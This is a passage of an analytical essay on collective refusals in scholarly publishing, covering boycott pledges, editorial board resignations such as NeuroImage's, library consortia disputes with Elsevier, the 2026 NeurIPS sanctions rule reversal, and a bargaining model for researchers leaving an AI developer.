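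The burden of keeping a pledge also varies. In a post, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni (2016) reported that keeping the Elsevier pledge for four years had hardly affected him. Two or three times he had to think a little longer about where to send a paper. He made two exceptions, both to referee papers that built heavily on his own work. He was also declining about twice as many requests to referee as he accepted, so turning down Elsevier left him more time for other publishers. Elsevier's editors could ask other researchers to referee instead.

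Reputation is supposed to hold signers to their word. When editors break a public promise to resign, anyone can see their names still on the masthead. Breaking the Cost of Knowledge pledge, however, carried almost no penalty. The list of names was public, but finding out who had kept the promise took a research project, and the researchers could not trace a fifth of the people.

### Thresholds

Some people who stay out of a boycott would join if enough others did. In Aaronson's *The battle against Elsevier gains momentum*, a reader who described himself as a budding researcher was spreading news of the boycott without signing it, because an Elsevier journal might be the best place for one of his papers in a few years. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed decisions like this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), defining a person's threshold as the number of others who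 must join before that person will.

Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 joins without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still join, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two participants, so nobody would follow. Raising one person's threshold by one reduces the number of participants from 100 to one.

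The size of a protest is a poor guide to how many people support it. A petition with a handful of names may have stalled for lack of one more signature that would have prompted others to sign, and an organiser who recruits a few people willing to act early may change the outcome completely. Gowers relied on this when he proposed a public list, since people would find it easier to act if they could see that others had.

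A chain of this kind can also run in reverse. If all 100 have joined and the person with threshold 50 drops out, the person with threshold 99 sees only 98 others and leaves. The person with threshold 98 then sees only 97 and leaves too, and this continues until only the 50 people with thresholds from 0 to 49 remain. In the Cost of Knowledge, signers could rarely see who had gone back to Elsevier. That probably slowed any chain of departures, but it also let people break their promise unnoticed.

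### Conditional pledges

Someone who would refuse to publish with Elsevier alongside 1,000 colleagues, but not alone, can safely sign a conditional pledge that takes effect only once 1,001 people have signed. Free Our Knowledge, a website founded by the neuroscientist Cooper Smout, hosts such pledges for researchers.

Such a pledge would get Granovetter's second group to act. If it took effect at three signatures, the person with threshold 0 and the two people with threshold 2 could all sign safely. Once it did, the person with threshold 3 would see three participants and join, and the rest would follow one by one.

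However, organisers do not know people's thresholds, so they must guess where to set the trigger. If they set it too low, the pledge binds a group too small to matter, and cautious people will not sign. If they set it too high, the pledge may never take effect. The owner would also learn that it had little to fear if a public count stopped at a third of the target, though organisers can keep the count private until the pledge takes effect.

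The larger difficulty is free riding. A conditional pledge means nobody has to refuse first, so it attracts people who would refuse if others did too, but it does little to attract those who would rather leave the refusing to others. The exception is a pledge that takes effect only if everyone signs, because then anyone who stays out blocks it. Unanimity is realistic for a board of 20 but not for a profession of many thousands.

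Signers can also break a conditional pledge once it takes effect, just as they can an ordinary one. The Free State Project asked American libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th signature, which came in 2016. By 2022 only about 6,000 participants had moved. Moving to another state is much harder than changing journals, so this is weak evidence of how many researchers would keep a conditional pledge, but reaching the trigger did not ensure that signers would keep their promise.

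### Two other pledges

Signers of the Cost of Knowledge agreed to a moderate sacrifice, since they could still publish with every other company. Signers of an earlier pledge agreed to give up much more. In 2000 Harold Varmus, a Nobel laureate and former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the biologists Patrick Brown and Michael Eisen circulated an open letter under the name Public Library of Science. It called on journals to let public archives distribute their papers free within six months of publication. Signers pledged that from September 2001 they would publish in, edit, review for and personally subscribe to only journals that had agreed.

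Nearly 34,000 scientists from 180 countries signed the Public Library of Science's open letter, pledging to boycott journals that did not make their papers free within six months of publication. The letter had a clear demand and a deadline, which the Cost of Knowledge boycott lacked. But few journals agreed, and most signers kept publishing where they had before. Keeping the promise would have shut a biologist out of nearly every journal that counted towards a job or a grant. Publishers could see this too, so the threat was not credible.

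The organisers then became publishers themselves, launching *PLoS Biology* through Public Library of Science in October 2003 and charging authors a fee so that anyone could read the papers. Many publishers later offered open access on similar terms. Congress also required researchers funded by the NIH to make their papers free within a year of publication, a policy the Research Works Act would have undone. These changes did far more than the boycott to open up biomedical papers. The letter helped indirectly, by bringing together the new publisher's founders.

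A 2018 pledge by machine-learning researchers required little sacrifice. Springer Nature had announced a subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University drafted a promise not to submit to it, review for it or edit it. More than 3,000 people signed, including some of the best-known researchers in the field. Most could keep the promise easily because machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences whose papers are free to read, and they already had a respected free journal of their own.

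*Nature Machine Intelligence* opened in January 2019 anyway and still sells subscriptions. It charges authors more than $10,000 to make a paper open to everyone. Its impact factor has been around 20 in recent years, several times that of most specialist journals. The signers had feared that it would become the main place to publish machine-learning research. It has not, but conferences were so dominant that this might not have happened even without the pledge. The journal mostly published work applying machine learning to medicine, chemistry, biology and robotics. Many of the researchers who wrote those papers had never signed the pledge, and publishing in a journal with *Nature* in its name mattered a great deal to them.

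## Editorial boards that resign together and found a rival journal

More than 3,000 machine-learning researchers pledged not to work for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, but scientists from other fields filled its pages. Editors who resign from an established journal can also be replaced, but they have two advantages over those researchers. They are few enough to agree to leave on the same day, and they know how to run a journal, so they can start one that competes for the same authors. Many of these new journals have done well, but the publishers have almost never given in and have usually kept the old journals going.

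### How a board leaves

Editors usually argue with a journal's owner for months over prices, standards or control before they leave. If the owner refuses to change, they resign together and announce a successor, ideally one that a university press or other host has already agreed to publish. They often finish handling papers already submitted to the old journal. Once the owner recruits new editors, authors must choose whether to stay with the established title or follow the former editors to the new one.

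An editor who resigns alone gains little, because a new journal needs most of the old board to attract good papers. Cumming therefore expects that either nearly everyone will leave and found a new journal, or a few people will drift away and nobody will found one. Resigning is safer if a society or press promises its support in advance, because editors then don't have to worry that the new journal will never open.

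Of the 39 boards that van Walsum and colleagues traced, 33 left one of the five biggest commercial publishers or Kluwer, which is now part of Springer Nature. Thirteen of those left Elsevier. None of the 39 moved to one of the big five. University presses and other university publishers took 16 of the new journals, and the Open Library of Humanities, a charity that charges neither readers nor authors, took five. Seven boards published independently.

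Almost every board complained about the journal's business model or who controlled it. In the 1990s and early 2000s boards objected mainly to subscription prices, and several founded cheaper subscription journals, some at less than half the old price. Since the late 2010s editors have objected more to article fees, publishers' interference and falling standards, and most of those leaving hybrid journals have founded diamond ones. Two people coded the motives separately and often disagreed about a board's second motive, so the figures on motives are less reliable than those on publishers.

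### *NeuroImage* and *Imaging Neuroscience*

*NeuroImage* was the leading brain imaging journal when its editors left Elsevier in April 2023. *Imaging Neuroscience opening editorial* (Smith, Bergmann and colleagues, 2023) gives the editors' side of the dispute. The editors had persuaded Elsevier to make every paper free to read from 2020, but Elsevier alone set the publication fee. The fee started at $3,000, and Elsevier raised it to $3,450 by 2022 without consulting the editors.

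In June 2022 the editors asked Elsevier to lower its open-access fee to below $2,000. Elsevier offered no reduction, and in March 2023 the editors wrote that they would all resign and start a new journal unless it cut the fee. Elsevier replied in April that the market supported $3,450. Its spokesman told The Transmitter that the closest competitor charged $3,900 (*Imaging journal editors resign over ‘extreme’ open-access fees*, 2023).

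All the editors of *NeuroImage* and a smaller companion journal, more than 40 people, resigned. MIT Press, a non-profit publisher, agreed to host their new journal, *Imaging Neuroscience*, which kept *NeuroImage*'s scope and entire editorial team. Within a few days, more than 1,200 people had volunteered to referee for it. It was taking submissions through free software by mid-May, about a month after the resignations. It charged $1,600 per paper, and nothing if the last author's main institution was in a country that spent less than $200 per person on research and development.

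Elsevier first had its own staff handle new submissions, then advertised two full-time, paid editorial posts in London. David Amaral, who edited a competing publisher's journal on autism, told The Transmitter that he expected submissions to shift rapidly to the new journal and found it hard to imagine both journals surviving.

In February 2026, Rick Anderson, the university librarian at Brigham Young University, published answers from Elsevier and MIT Press to a set of questions in The Scholarly Kitchen. Elsevier said that submissions to *NeuroImage* fell at first but had since returned to their earlier level of 2,400 to 3,000 a year. *Imaging Neuroscience* received 878 submissions in 2024 and 865 in 2025, more than the 525 and 750 that MIT Press had planned for. One reader of the article used OpenAlex, a free index of research, to count the papers in each journal and the share with authors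 in China and the United States.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuroImage*: papers | 768 | 581 | 461 | 671 |
| with authors in China | 15% | 18% | 42% | 34% |
| with authors in the US | 47% | 43% | 27% | 29% |
| *Imaging Neuroscience*: papers | – | 66 | 359 | 446 |
| with authors in China | – | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| with authors in the US | – | 41% | 54% | 51% |

Elsevier told Anderson that *NeuroImage* published 10% more papers in 2025 than before the board left. That cannot be true if Elsevier was comparing with 2022, since the reader counted 768 papers for that year and the editors remembered almost 1,000. It could be true if Elsevier was comparing with the months just before the resignations, when output may already have been falling.

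The successor attracted about half of the American papers. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives about 360 papers with American authors in *NeuroImage* in 2022 and 195 in 2025, when *Imaging Neuroscience* published about 227. Over the same period, the number of *NeuroImage* papers with Chinese authors roughly doubled, from about 115 to 228. Elsevier reported a similar shift in submissions, with 65% coming from Asia in 2025, up from 26% in 2022. It attributed this to the growth of Asian research, cheaper imaging methods and the journal's broader scope. Gradual growth cannot be the whole explanation, because the share of *NeuroImage* papers with Chinese authors jumped from 18% to 42% in the first full year after the editors left.

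It is too early to tell whether the quality of *NeuroImage* has fallen. Elsevier pointed to its own citation measure, CiteScore, which was 11.2 for 2021 and 10.8 for 2024. But the 2024 score covers papers published from 2021 to 2024, and another reader objected that the old editors were responsible for most of them. A third reader noted that the journal's impact factor had dropped from 7.4 to 4.5. That drop is weak evidence about the new editors, because the latest impact factor at the time counted papers from 2022 and 2023, and the old team had accepted most of those.

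MIT Press offered a better comparison, reporting that papers published in *Imaging Neuroscience* in 2024 and 2025 had more citations on average than those published in *NeuroImage* in the same years. These are early counts from an interested party, and well-known authors may attract citations wherever they publish. MIT Press also reported rejecting 67% of submissions, but the journal received 1,743 submissions and published 797 papers in 2024 and 2025, which suggests a lower rate, even allowing for papers left over from 2023. The journal was due to receive its first impact factor in 2026, and MIT Press expected the impact factor to bring in more authors.

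The editors obtained a low fee only at the journal they founded, where MIT Press has since cut it to $1,400. According to one reader, *NeuroImage* charges $2,000 more, which would put its fee close to the $3,450 that the editors had objected to.

Elsevier probably lost less money by refusing than it would have lost by agreeing. At list prices, cutting the fee to $2,000 would have cost it about $1.1 million a year on 768 papers. If the resignations caused the whole drop in *NeuroImage*'s output from its 2022 level, Elsevier lost about $0.6 million in fees in 2023, $1.1 million in 2024 and $0.3 million in 2025. It also avoided the expense of producing those papers, and did not encourage its other boards to ask for the same cut. But it had to pay for editorial work that academics had done for small stipends. These figures ignore discounts, but they suggest that a credible threat from the entire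 board of a leading journal was not enough to make Elsevier cut the fee, because it could recruit other editors and authors.

### Earlier successors

A mass resignation in 2001 helped make it easy for machine-learning researchers to boycott *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2018. Forty members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, which Kluwer published, resigned in support of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which the AI researcher Leslie Kaelbling had founded the year before and which made its papers free online. The new journal was already running, so the editors took little risk by leaving. It became one of the most respected journals in the field. Springer Nature still publishes *Machine Learning*.

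The European Economic Association took longer to build up its new journal. Its official journal had been the *European Economic Review*, which Elsevier owned, so when the association left over pricing it had to start a new one, the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, with MIT Press as publisher. In 2010, seven years after the first issue, the British ranking guide that business schools use gave the new journal its top grade, one above the old journal's. Cumming considers this the clearest case of a successful exit, and he notes that other finance and economics journals of about the same age were not yet in the guide.

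In 2015, 37 editors and board members resigned from *Lingua*, an Elsevier linguistics journal, in a dispute over fees and open access. They founded *Glossa*, which the Open Library of Humanities now publishes. An editor at The Scholarly Kitchen (2015) professed confusion that the group had expected a company to give them a profitable journal. Elsevier kept *Lingua* and continued it with new editors, which inspired the term "zombie journal", according to Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online education. In 2019, the board of the *Journal of Informetrics*, which publishes research on the measurement of science, left Elsevier and founded *Quantitative Science Studies* at MIT Press.

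In a 2013 study that Inside Higher Ed summarised, Todd Carpenter looked at ten journals that had lost their editors to a new competitor. The new journal had the higher impact factor in six pairs and the old one in four. This is about what we would expect if the two were equally strong, which is impressive for journals that had started without a reputation of their own. But successors that failed early would have had no impact factor to compare, so the sample probably favours the new journals. Carpenter thought such departures had made little difference to publishing as a whole.

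Siler (2025), in *The Diverging Fates of Breakaway and Zombie Journals*, studied three pairs of abandoned and successor journals, in linguistics, bibliometrics and mathematics. He used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how a journal changed after the split with how comparison journals changed over the same period, to avoid mistaking a shared trend for an effect of the resignation. The successors quickly won market share from the journals their editors had left. The abandoned journals published fewer papers, received fewer citations and attracted authors of lower standing.

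Elsewhere, van Walsum and colleagues call the fall in citations that Siler reported in a 2026 article mild, and say it came immediately after the split. Three pairs of journals are also too few to represent the rest, especially since Siler chose early and well-known cases.

In linguistics and bibliometrics, Siler found the same change of authors as at *NeuroImage*. Most authors who moved to the new journals were in North America and Europe, and authors in China replaced many of them at the old ones. He attributes this to differences in how Chinese and Western institutions reward research. A researcher whose employer counts papers in journals with an impact factor has good reason to prefer the old journal.

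### Which boards find somewhere to go

Van Walsum and colleagues studied 39 pairs, collecting only cases with a successor journal. Cumming also included cases without one, and found that the departing editors or their society had launched or planned a new journal in 25 of the 57 mass resignations on the Retraction Watch list.

| | Mass resignations | Successor launched or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher owned the title, and a society had adopted it | 7 | 6 (86%) |
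| Publisher owned the title, no society involved | 38 | 17 (45%) |
| Society owned the title | 8 | 1 (13%) |
| Independent or unclear owner | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| Medicine and life sciences | 19 | 3 (16%) |
| All other fields | 38 | 22 (58%) |

A society, unlike a board on its own, can lend a new journal its name, members and official status. When the editors of Wiley's *Indoor Air* left, for example, the successor belonged to the old journal's affiliated society. The German logic society publishes the successor to Wiley's *Mathematical Logic Quarterly*.

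If the society owns the title, however, the old journal keeps its name, and the editors may be in dispute with the society itself. In 2026, 41 editors and board members left the *Review of Social Economy* after the association that owns it renewed its contract with Taylor & Francis. They plan to start their own journal, which would be the only successor to any of the eight society-owned titles.

The figure of six in seven includes successors to *Design Studies* and *Games and Economic Behavior* that were only plans in October 2026, although the editors of *Design Studies* had resigned in 2023. Without them the rate falls to four in seven, and the difference between that and the 17 in 38 where no society was involved could easily be due to chance. Cumming also counts a journal as launched once its editors have announced its title and host, so some of the other successors may not have published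 anything yet.

A society's support does not guarantee that a board will leave its publisher either. The American Committee on Asian Economic Studies had chosen each editor-in-chief of Elsevier's *Journal of Asian Economics* since 1990, with the publisher's agreement. In 2020 Elsevier offered the editor a final one-year contract and took over choosing her successor. A former editor and others wrote in her support, but Elsevier did not change its decision. The society lost its journal, and nobody founded a replacement. There was no mass resignation, so the case is not among the 57.

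The gap between medicine and other fields is larger and more reliable. It would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times, and it remains when Cumming leaves out successors that were only planned. He attributes it to the scarcity of non-profit hosts in medicine, though he acknowledges that the field may also have different customs or rely more on the databases that index journals. The data of van Walsum and colleagues show a similar pattern, with ten successors in the humanities and arts, ten in mathematics, and only one in the medical and health sciences.

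When the board of *Evolutionary Ecology* left its publisher in 1998 to found a rival journal, SPARC, a coalition of libraries, supported the new journal through its early years, according to Open Access Directory's *Journal declarations of independence*. Of the 23 successors on Cumming's list with a known host, 12 went to non-profit or diamond platforms, five to university presses, one to a society and five to commercial publishers. Five of the eight founded before 2023 went to non-commercial hosts, as did 13 of the 15 founded since.

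The share of resigning boards that founded a successor journal was 44% both before 2023 and afterwards, even as non-profit platforms grew. If a shortage of hosts were the main obstacle, we might have expected that share to rise. Cumming points out, however, that better hosts may also have discouraged publishers from provoking the boards most able to leave, and disputes avoided in this way would not appear on the list.

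Academic institutions can host an editorial board that resigns because a journal costs little to run. Researchers who left a frontier developer together would need a far richer host to keep training models at the same level.

A dispute in game theory is now testing how much a society's support helps a rival journal. In July 2026 Elsevier declined to renew the contract of Hervé Moulin, the editor-in-chief of *Games and Economic Behavior*, citing "closer alignment with Elsevier strategic priorities and publishing policies". The other editors resigned, as did 58 of the 62 advisory editors. The Game Theory Society is also leaving and is exploring an open-access journal that it would own. Cumming thinks this is the dispute most likely to repeat what happened with the *European Economic Review*. In October the new journal did not yet have a name or a host.

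### Who gains and who loses

No owner gave in to the editors in any of the 25 disputes in Cumming's data where the editors or their society launched or planned a successor journal. Editors who have settled at a new journal are hard to win back, but boards may also start journals only when they can see that the owner will not change its mind.

**Researchers often get a journal they prefer.** Editors have founded cheaper or free journals in a large minority of these disputes, and the best-known ones have attracted good authors within a few years. The benefit goes mainly to people who can take the career risk of publishing in a journal without an impact factor. One reader of The Scholarly Kitchen suggested that the authors who moved to *Imaging Neuroscience* first were already established. A new journal also doesn't always reduce what a field spends. At list prices, authors paid *NeuroImage*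 about $2.6 million for about 770 papers in 2022, and paid the two journals together nearly $3 million for about 1,100 papers in 2025.

A successor can also come to resemble the journals its founders left. In 1996 Shu-Kun Lin resigned as editor of Springer's *Molecules* and relaunched it with MDPI, which he had founded. According to Open Access Directory, Springer sued over the name and later dropped the case. MDPI grew into one of the largest commercial open-access publishers, and three of its journals have since had editors resign together. Cumming attributes two of those group resignations mainly to pressure to publish more papers.

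**The owner usually suffers a small or temporary loss.** The three abandoned journals Siler studied declined, the *European Economic Review* fell behind its successor in the rankings, and *NeuroImage* lost about half of its American papers. But the owner can often find new authors, and losing one journal hardly affects a publisher with thousands. The largest yearly shortfall at *NeuroImage*, about $1.1 million, was roughly 0.03% of the £2.7 billion that RELX's scientific and medical division took in during 2025.

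Amaral had hoped that if *Imaging Neuroscience* succeeded, large publishers would be more open to negotiating. They may have made concessions in private, but three years later Elsevier was still willing to risk losing another leading board by replacing the editor of *Games and Economic Behavior*.

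## Refusals by universities, library consortia and scientific societies

Elsevier can replace a journal's editors and authors more easily than the universities that pay for it. When a university refuses to renew a subscription, one decision covers everybody who works there, so nobody has to check whether thousands of individuals are keeping a promise. A consortium, a group of libraries that bargains jointly with publishers, can extend that decision to a whole country.

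A university that lets a journal subscription lapse withholds money from the publisher, which the signers of the Cost of Knowledge boycott pledge could not do. This refusal is also easier to keep up than a pledge, because the subscription stays lapsed until somebody signs a new one. Researchers and students lose access to new papers, and their complaints are the main pressure on the university to settle.

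However, universities rarely tell academics where to publish. During a dispute, researchers can keep giving Elsevier their papers and referee reports while their library refuses to pay for its journals.

### Four disputes with Elsevier

By 2015 many universities were paying Elsevier twice, once for subscriptions and again in fees for the individual papers their researchers chose to make free to read. They wanted a single contract that covered both.

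The Dutch universities acted first. They wanted every paper by a Dutch author to be free to read at no extra cost, and when talks stalled in 2015, their association asked academics who edited Elsevier journals to resign. If that failed, it planned to ask referees, and then authors, to stop working for the company. The two sides settled about five months later, before any Dutch university had lost access. Elsevier agreed to open Dutch papers gradually, with a target of only 30% by 2018. Heyman and colleagues note that the agreement soon drew criticism.

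Sweden's national library consortium, Bibsam, asked Elsevier for access to its journals and immediate open access for Swedish papers at a sustainable price, then cancelled a contract worth around €12 million a year. *No Deal* (Fraser, Hobert and colleagues, 2021) reports that universities, research institutes and government agencies had no access to new Elsevier papers from mid-2018 to the end of 2019. A new contract in January 2020 restored access and let Swedish authors publish open access without paying separately, which is essentially what Bibsam had asked for.

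The University of California wanted open access for all its papers and a lower total bill from Elsevier, which it had been paying more than $10 million a year. It broke off talks in early 2019, and Elsevier cut off its access that summer. In March 2021 the two announced a four-year agreement that covered open access in almost all of Elsevier's journals, including the *Cell* and *Lancet* families, which the company had previously kept out of such deals. The libraries paid the first $1,000 of each article fee and asked authors who had grants to pay the rest.

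The German dispute lasted longest. Projekt DEAL, which an alliance of research organisations set up in 2014 to negotiate for the whole country, had three demands:

- permanent access to all of a publisher's journals;
- automatic open access for papers by German authors;
- a reasonable price based on the number of papers published.

Talks with Elsevier began in 2016. About 70 institutions let their contracts lapse at the end of that year, and Elsevier cut them off but restored access six weeks later. Another 110 or so let theirs lapse a year later. When the talks collapsed in July 2018, Elsevier again cut off access to new issues. By the start of 2019, more than 200 institutions had no contract, including the Max Planck Society.

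Wiley accepted DEAL's terms in January 2019 and Springer Nature did so in January 2020, each for €2,750 per paper. Elsevier did not sign until September 2023. Its agreement, which runs to the end of 2028, gives German institutions reading access and open access publishing, at roughly €2,500 per paper in most of its subscription journals. That is slightly less than Wiley and Springer Nature had accepted. DEAL thus got most of what it had asked for, nearly seven years after the first contracts lapsed.

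These cases might suggest that universities get more if they are willing to lose access. Finland fits the pattern. UNIFI, which represents the country's universities, demanded that Elsevier stop raising prices and let subscription fees also pay for open access. In January 2018 the Finnish consortium settled for a three-year contract that gave 35 institutions access to about 1,850 journals (infoDOCKET, *FinELib and Elsevier Reach Agreement for Subscription Access and Open Access Publishing*, 2018). Authors got only a 50% discount on article fees (Aalto University, *FinELib and Elsevier reach agreement*).

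But the weaker settlements were also the earlier ones, so publishers may have become more willing to sell open access contracts over time. Wiley and Springer Nature signed such contracts in Germany without a similar loss of access. The refusals probably affected when Elsevier signed and at what price more than whether it signed at all.

None of these settlements ended bundling, which was Gowers's main complaint. DEAL had asked for a larger bundle, covering every journal a publisher owned.

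### What German researchers did without access

Fraser and colleagues tested whether losing access changed where German researchers published and what they cited. They collected about 892,000 papers from 2012 to 2020 with at least one author at an institution that had let its contract lapse. They kept the 410,084 whose first and last authors both worked at such institutions, because those two authors usually decide where to submit a paper. This step also removed papers with fewer than two references, which were mostly editorials, corrections and abstracts.

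They calculated Elsevier's share of these papers for each year. They also counted the papers' references to articles published no more than two years earlier, since many institutions had kept their access to older issues.

| | 2012 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier's share of the papers | 24.2% | 23.3% | 20.6% |
| Elsevier's share of their recent references | 22.8% | 24.9% | 23.9% |

Elsevier's share of the papers peaked at 25.3% in 2015 and was already falling before the 2018 cut-off. The two biggest yearly drops were 1.1 percentage points in 2019 and 1.6 in 2020. Elsevier would have published about 1,400 more of these papers in 2020 if it had kept its 2018 share, or about 700 more if its share had kept falling at the pace of 2015 to 2018. On these assumptions, the loss of access reduced the number of papers Elsevier published from this group by between 6% and 12%.

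Even that range is uncertain because the study has no comparison group outside Germany. Some authors probably moved to Wiley and Springer Nature because those publishers now made German papers free to read automatically, rather than out of anger at Elsevier. Across all publishers, the number of papers that German authors made free to read in subscription journals rose from 3,067 in 2018 to 14,376 in 2020. Elsevier's share fell more in the two years after the cut-off than in the two years before it in only 10 of the 22 disciplines. But papers can take well over a year to appear in fields such as economics, so the full reaction may have come after 2020.

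Researchers had said they would react more strongly. In a survey of 384 medical researchers at the University of Münster, 29% said they would no longer write or review for Elsevier. Fraser and colleagues contrast this with a fall of only 2.6 percentage points in Elsevier's share of all papers. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because Elsevier had less than a quarter of the papers to begin with. It is fairer to compare the survey with the fall of up to 12% in Elsevier's own papers, which is still less than half of what the survey suggested.

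Elsevier could easily bear this loss. The German institutions contributed to only 2.5 to 3% of the world's papers, so losing a tenth of their contribution would have reduced its output by well under 1%. The universities' refusal mattered mainly because they stopped paying for subscriptions.

### Other routes to the papers

The loss of access had even less effect on what German researchers cited. Elsevier's share of recent references fell by only one percentage point after 2018, and the proportion of papers that cited at least one recent Elsevier article stayed at around 57%. Researchers were evidently still finding the articles, or at least enough information to cite them.

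Researchers who lost access to a journal could email the author for a copy, ask a library to borrow the article from another library, or look for a free version online. In a Bibsam survey of 4,221 Swedish researchers, 26% said that when they could not get an article they looked on ResearchGate, a networking site where academics post their papers. Another 14% said they used Sci-Hub, a website that distributes pirated papers. Although 23% said they got articles through their library, Swedish libraries recorded no increase in requests to borrow articles from other libraries in the nine months after the cancellation.

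Some of these routes infringe copyright. One study cited by Fraser and colleagues found that more than half of the articles on ResearchGate broke copyright rules or publishers' policies, and Elsevier was among the publishers that sued the site in 2018. A university that can hold out with little disruption may therefore owe part of its bargaining power to copying that it cannot officially recommend. Sci-Hub download logs from Germany show no rise in Elsevier's share during the six-week cut-off in early 2017, but the cut-off was short and affected only some institutions.

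Losing access still slowed researchers down. In Sweden, 54% of respondents said it had harmed their work, and 66% in Münster said they needed longer to find literature. A poll of about 7,300 people at the University of California found that 33% felt a significant impact, rising to 52% in the health sciences. Some of the damage may also not show up in references, since people sometimes cite papers they have not read. But the inconvenience was small enough for universities to put up with it for years. In Cumming's terms, other routes to papers made leaving easier, which made the threat to stay away credible.

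### Contracts since 2023

These contracts expire after a few years, and each renewal gives universities another chance to refuse. A concession written into a contract also lasts for its full term, unlike the unwritten one Wiley made to the boards of the *European Law Journal* in 2018.

A more recent refusal ended within weeks. The Council of Australasian University Librarians, which bargains for universities in Australia and New Zealand, announced in late 2025 that it would not sign a joint contract with Elsevier for 2026. The University of Wollongong's *Update on Elsevier negotiations* listed the points of disagreement as price transparency, the structure of the deal and whether it would include Elsevier's fully open access journals. The universities had all agreed to pause talks in November. Talks restarted in December and led to an agreement in principle by the 16th, according to Universities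 New Zealand's *In-principle agreement reached with global academic publisher Elsevier* (2025), which described the reduction for the sector as substantial. The University of Auckland's *Elsevier academic journals* adds that authors could publish any number of open access papers in Elsevier's subscription journals, including *Cell* and *The Lancet*. Elsevier kept its fully open access journals out of the deal.

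The earlier cut-offs may have helped, since universities in three countries had by then gone without Elsevier's journals for at least 18 months. Elsevier may also have had little left to concede, because contracts that included open access publishing had become normal. In October 2026 it renewed its agreement with a Japanese consortium for three years and removed the annual limit on open access papers, according to its press release, *OASE+ and Elsevier Agree Next-Phase Read and Publish Agreement* (2026).

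### The sanctions rule at NeurIPS

In the spring of 2026, scientific societies in China obtained a much faster reversal from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference run by a foundation based in California. A boycott could have damaged the conference badly because so many researchers in the field are Chinese. In 2025 China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented there, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

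On 23 March 2026 the organisers published a handbook that barred submissions from institutions under US sanctions and linked to a government search tool covering many kinds of restriction. As Baptista reported for Reuters, earlier rules had excluded only people and organisations on the Specially Designated Nationals list, which the US Treasury often uses against militants and drug traffickers. The new rule would have shut out companies such as Huawei.

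Two days later the China Computer Federation, a professional society, called on Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do any work for it, such as refereeing. It threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended publications if the organisers did not change the rule, according to *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (Zhan, 2026), a report in the newspaper *Guangming Daily*. Chinese universities often use this list to judge their staff.

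On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national federation of scientific societies, stopped funding travel to the conference. It also stopped counting papers accepted there as representative achievements in applications for its grants (CAST, *Statement*, 2026). Later that day the organisers apologised and restored the narrower restriction.

The Chinese societies could weaken the temptation to free ride, which the organisers of a boycott pledge can hardly do. CAST refused to count NeurIPS papers, which reduced the career benefit of submitting one. The Computer Federation's threat could have reduced that benefit much further.

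The boycott may not have caused the reversal. NeurIPS (2026) said that it had linked to a tool covering more than the law required because of a miscommunication with its lawyers, and that it had never intended the wider restriction. Researchers elsewhere had also protested. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) describes a computer scientist in Singapore, at an institution the rule did not affect, who announced on 26 March that she would not referee for the conference. The organisers might have corrected the mistake anyway once enough people pointed it out. But they did not correct it in the two days after the Computer Federation's statement, and they acted soon after CAST's, so the boycott probably at least made them act faster.

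NeurIPS also had far less to lose by giving way than Elsevier did. If its explanation is right, it gained nothing from the wider rule and could return to the old one by changing a link and a few lines of text. Elsevier stood to lose revenue on each contract, and universities elsewhere might have demanded the same terms. NeurIPS was also short of time. Papers were due in May and it needed referees soon afterwards, whereas Elsevier could keep selling its journals to everyone else while it waited for the German universities.

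A refusal can win only what the organisation it targets has the power to grant. If US law had required the wider rule, the outcome would have been different, because the organisers could have complied or moved the foundation abroad but could not have changed the rule. In 2004 it was the US Treasury that reversed a sanctions ruling that would have forced journals to get government permission to edit papers from countries under embargo.

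CAST did not lift its measures after the organisers gave way. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China in April that many colleagues had decided not to submit, fearing that submitting would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers, while others were undecided. An institution can make people take part in a refusal whether or not they agree with it, and can continue the refusal after the target concedes. That may make the next target less willing to concede, because yielding to a threat makes sense only if it ends the punishment.

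## What an AI company loses when researchers refuse to work for it

NeurIPS gave way quickly partly because it needed referees within weeks. A frontier developer has more time, because it can keep selling its existing model while it replaces the people who left.

### The bargaining model at a frontier developer

In Cumming's model, an owner drops a disputed decision only if the people who object would really leave and the owner would lose more from their departure (L) than it would gain from the decision (G).

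An editorial board that resigns can take a large share of its journal's reputation with it. AI researchers who quit take only what they know, and leave behind the weights, the computers, the customers and the brand. The company also keeps some of their knowledge, because the remaining staff share much of it and the records of past experiments stay on its servers. So the share of the company's value that leaves with them, θ, is probably small unless a large part of the research staff quits at once. But even a small share of a very valuable company could be worth billions of dollars.

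Cumming compares journals with software projects. After Oracle acquired the office suite OpenOffice, the suite's volunteer developers set up a foundation in 2010 and continued the program as LibreOffice, while Oracle kept the OpenOffice name. They could do this because the licence let anyone copy the code. Researchers who leave a frontier developer cannot lawfully take its weights, so they would have to train a new model from scratch.

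An AI company gains far more from going ahead than a publisher does in any publishing dispute. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, 2026) reported from a securities filing that Anthropic took in $17 billion in that quarter. If a new model would raise such a company's revenue by, for illustration, 10%, each month of delay would cost it about $570 million in sales, though less in profit because running the model is expensive. By comparison, cutting *NeuroImage*'s fee to $2,000 would have cost Elsevier about $1.1 million a year.

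Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A pause would be expensive for such a company because it would probably have to pay many of those bills even if it didn't release a new model.

If a month's delay costs the company about the same whatever its cause, we can compare G and L in months. Staff who want two more months of testing should expect the company to agree only if their departure would set back its next model by more than two months, or help a rival by a similar amount. If they want two extra months before every release, the company would have to expect a much longer setback before agreeing.

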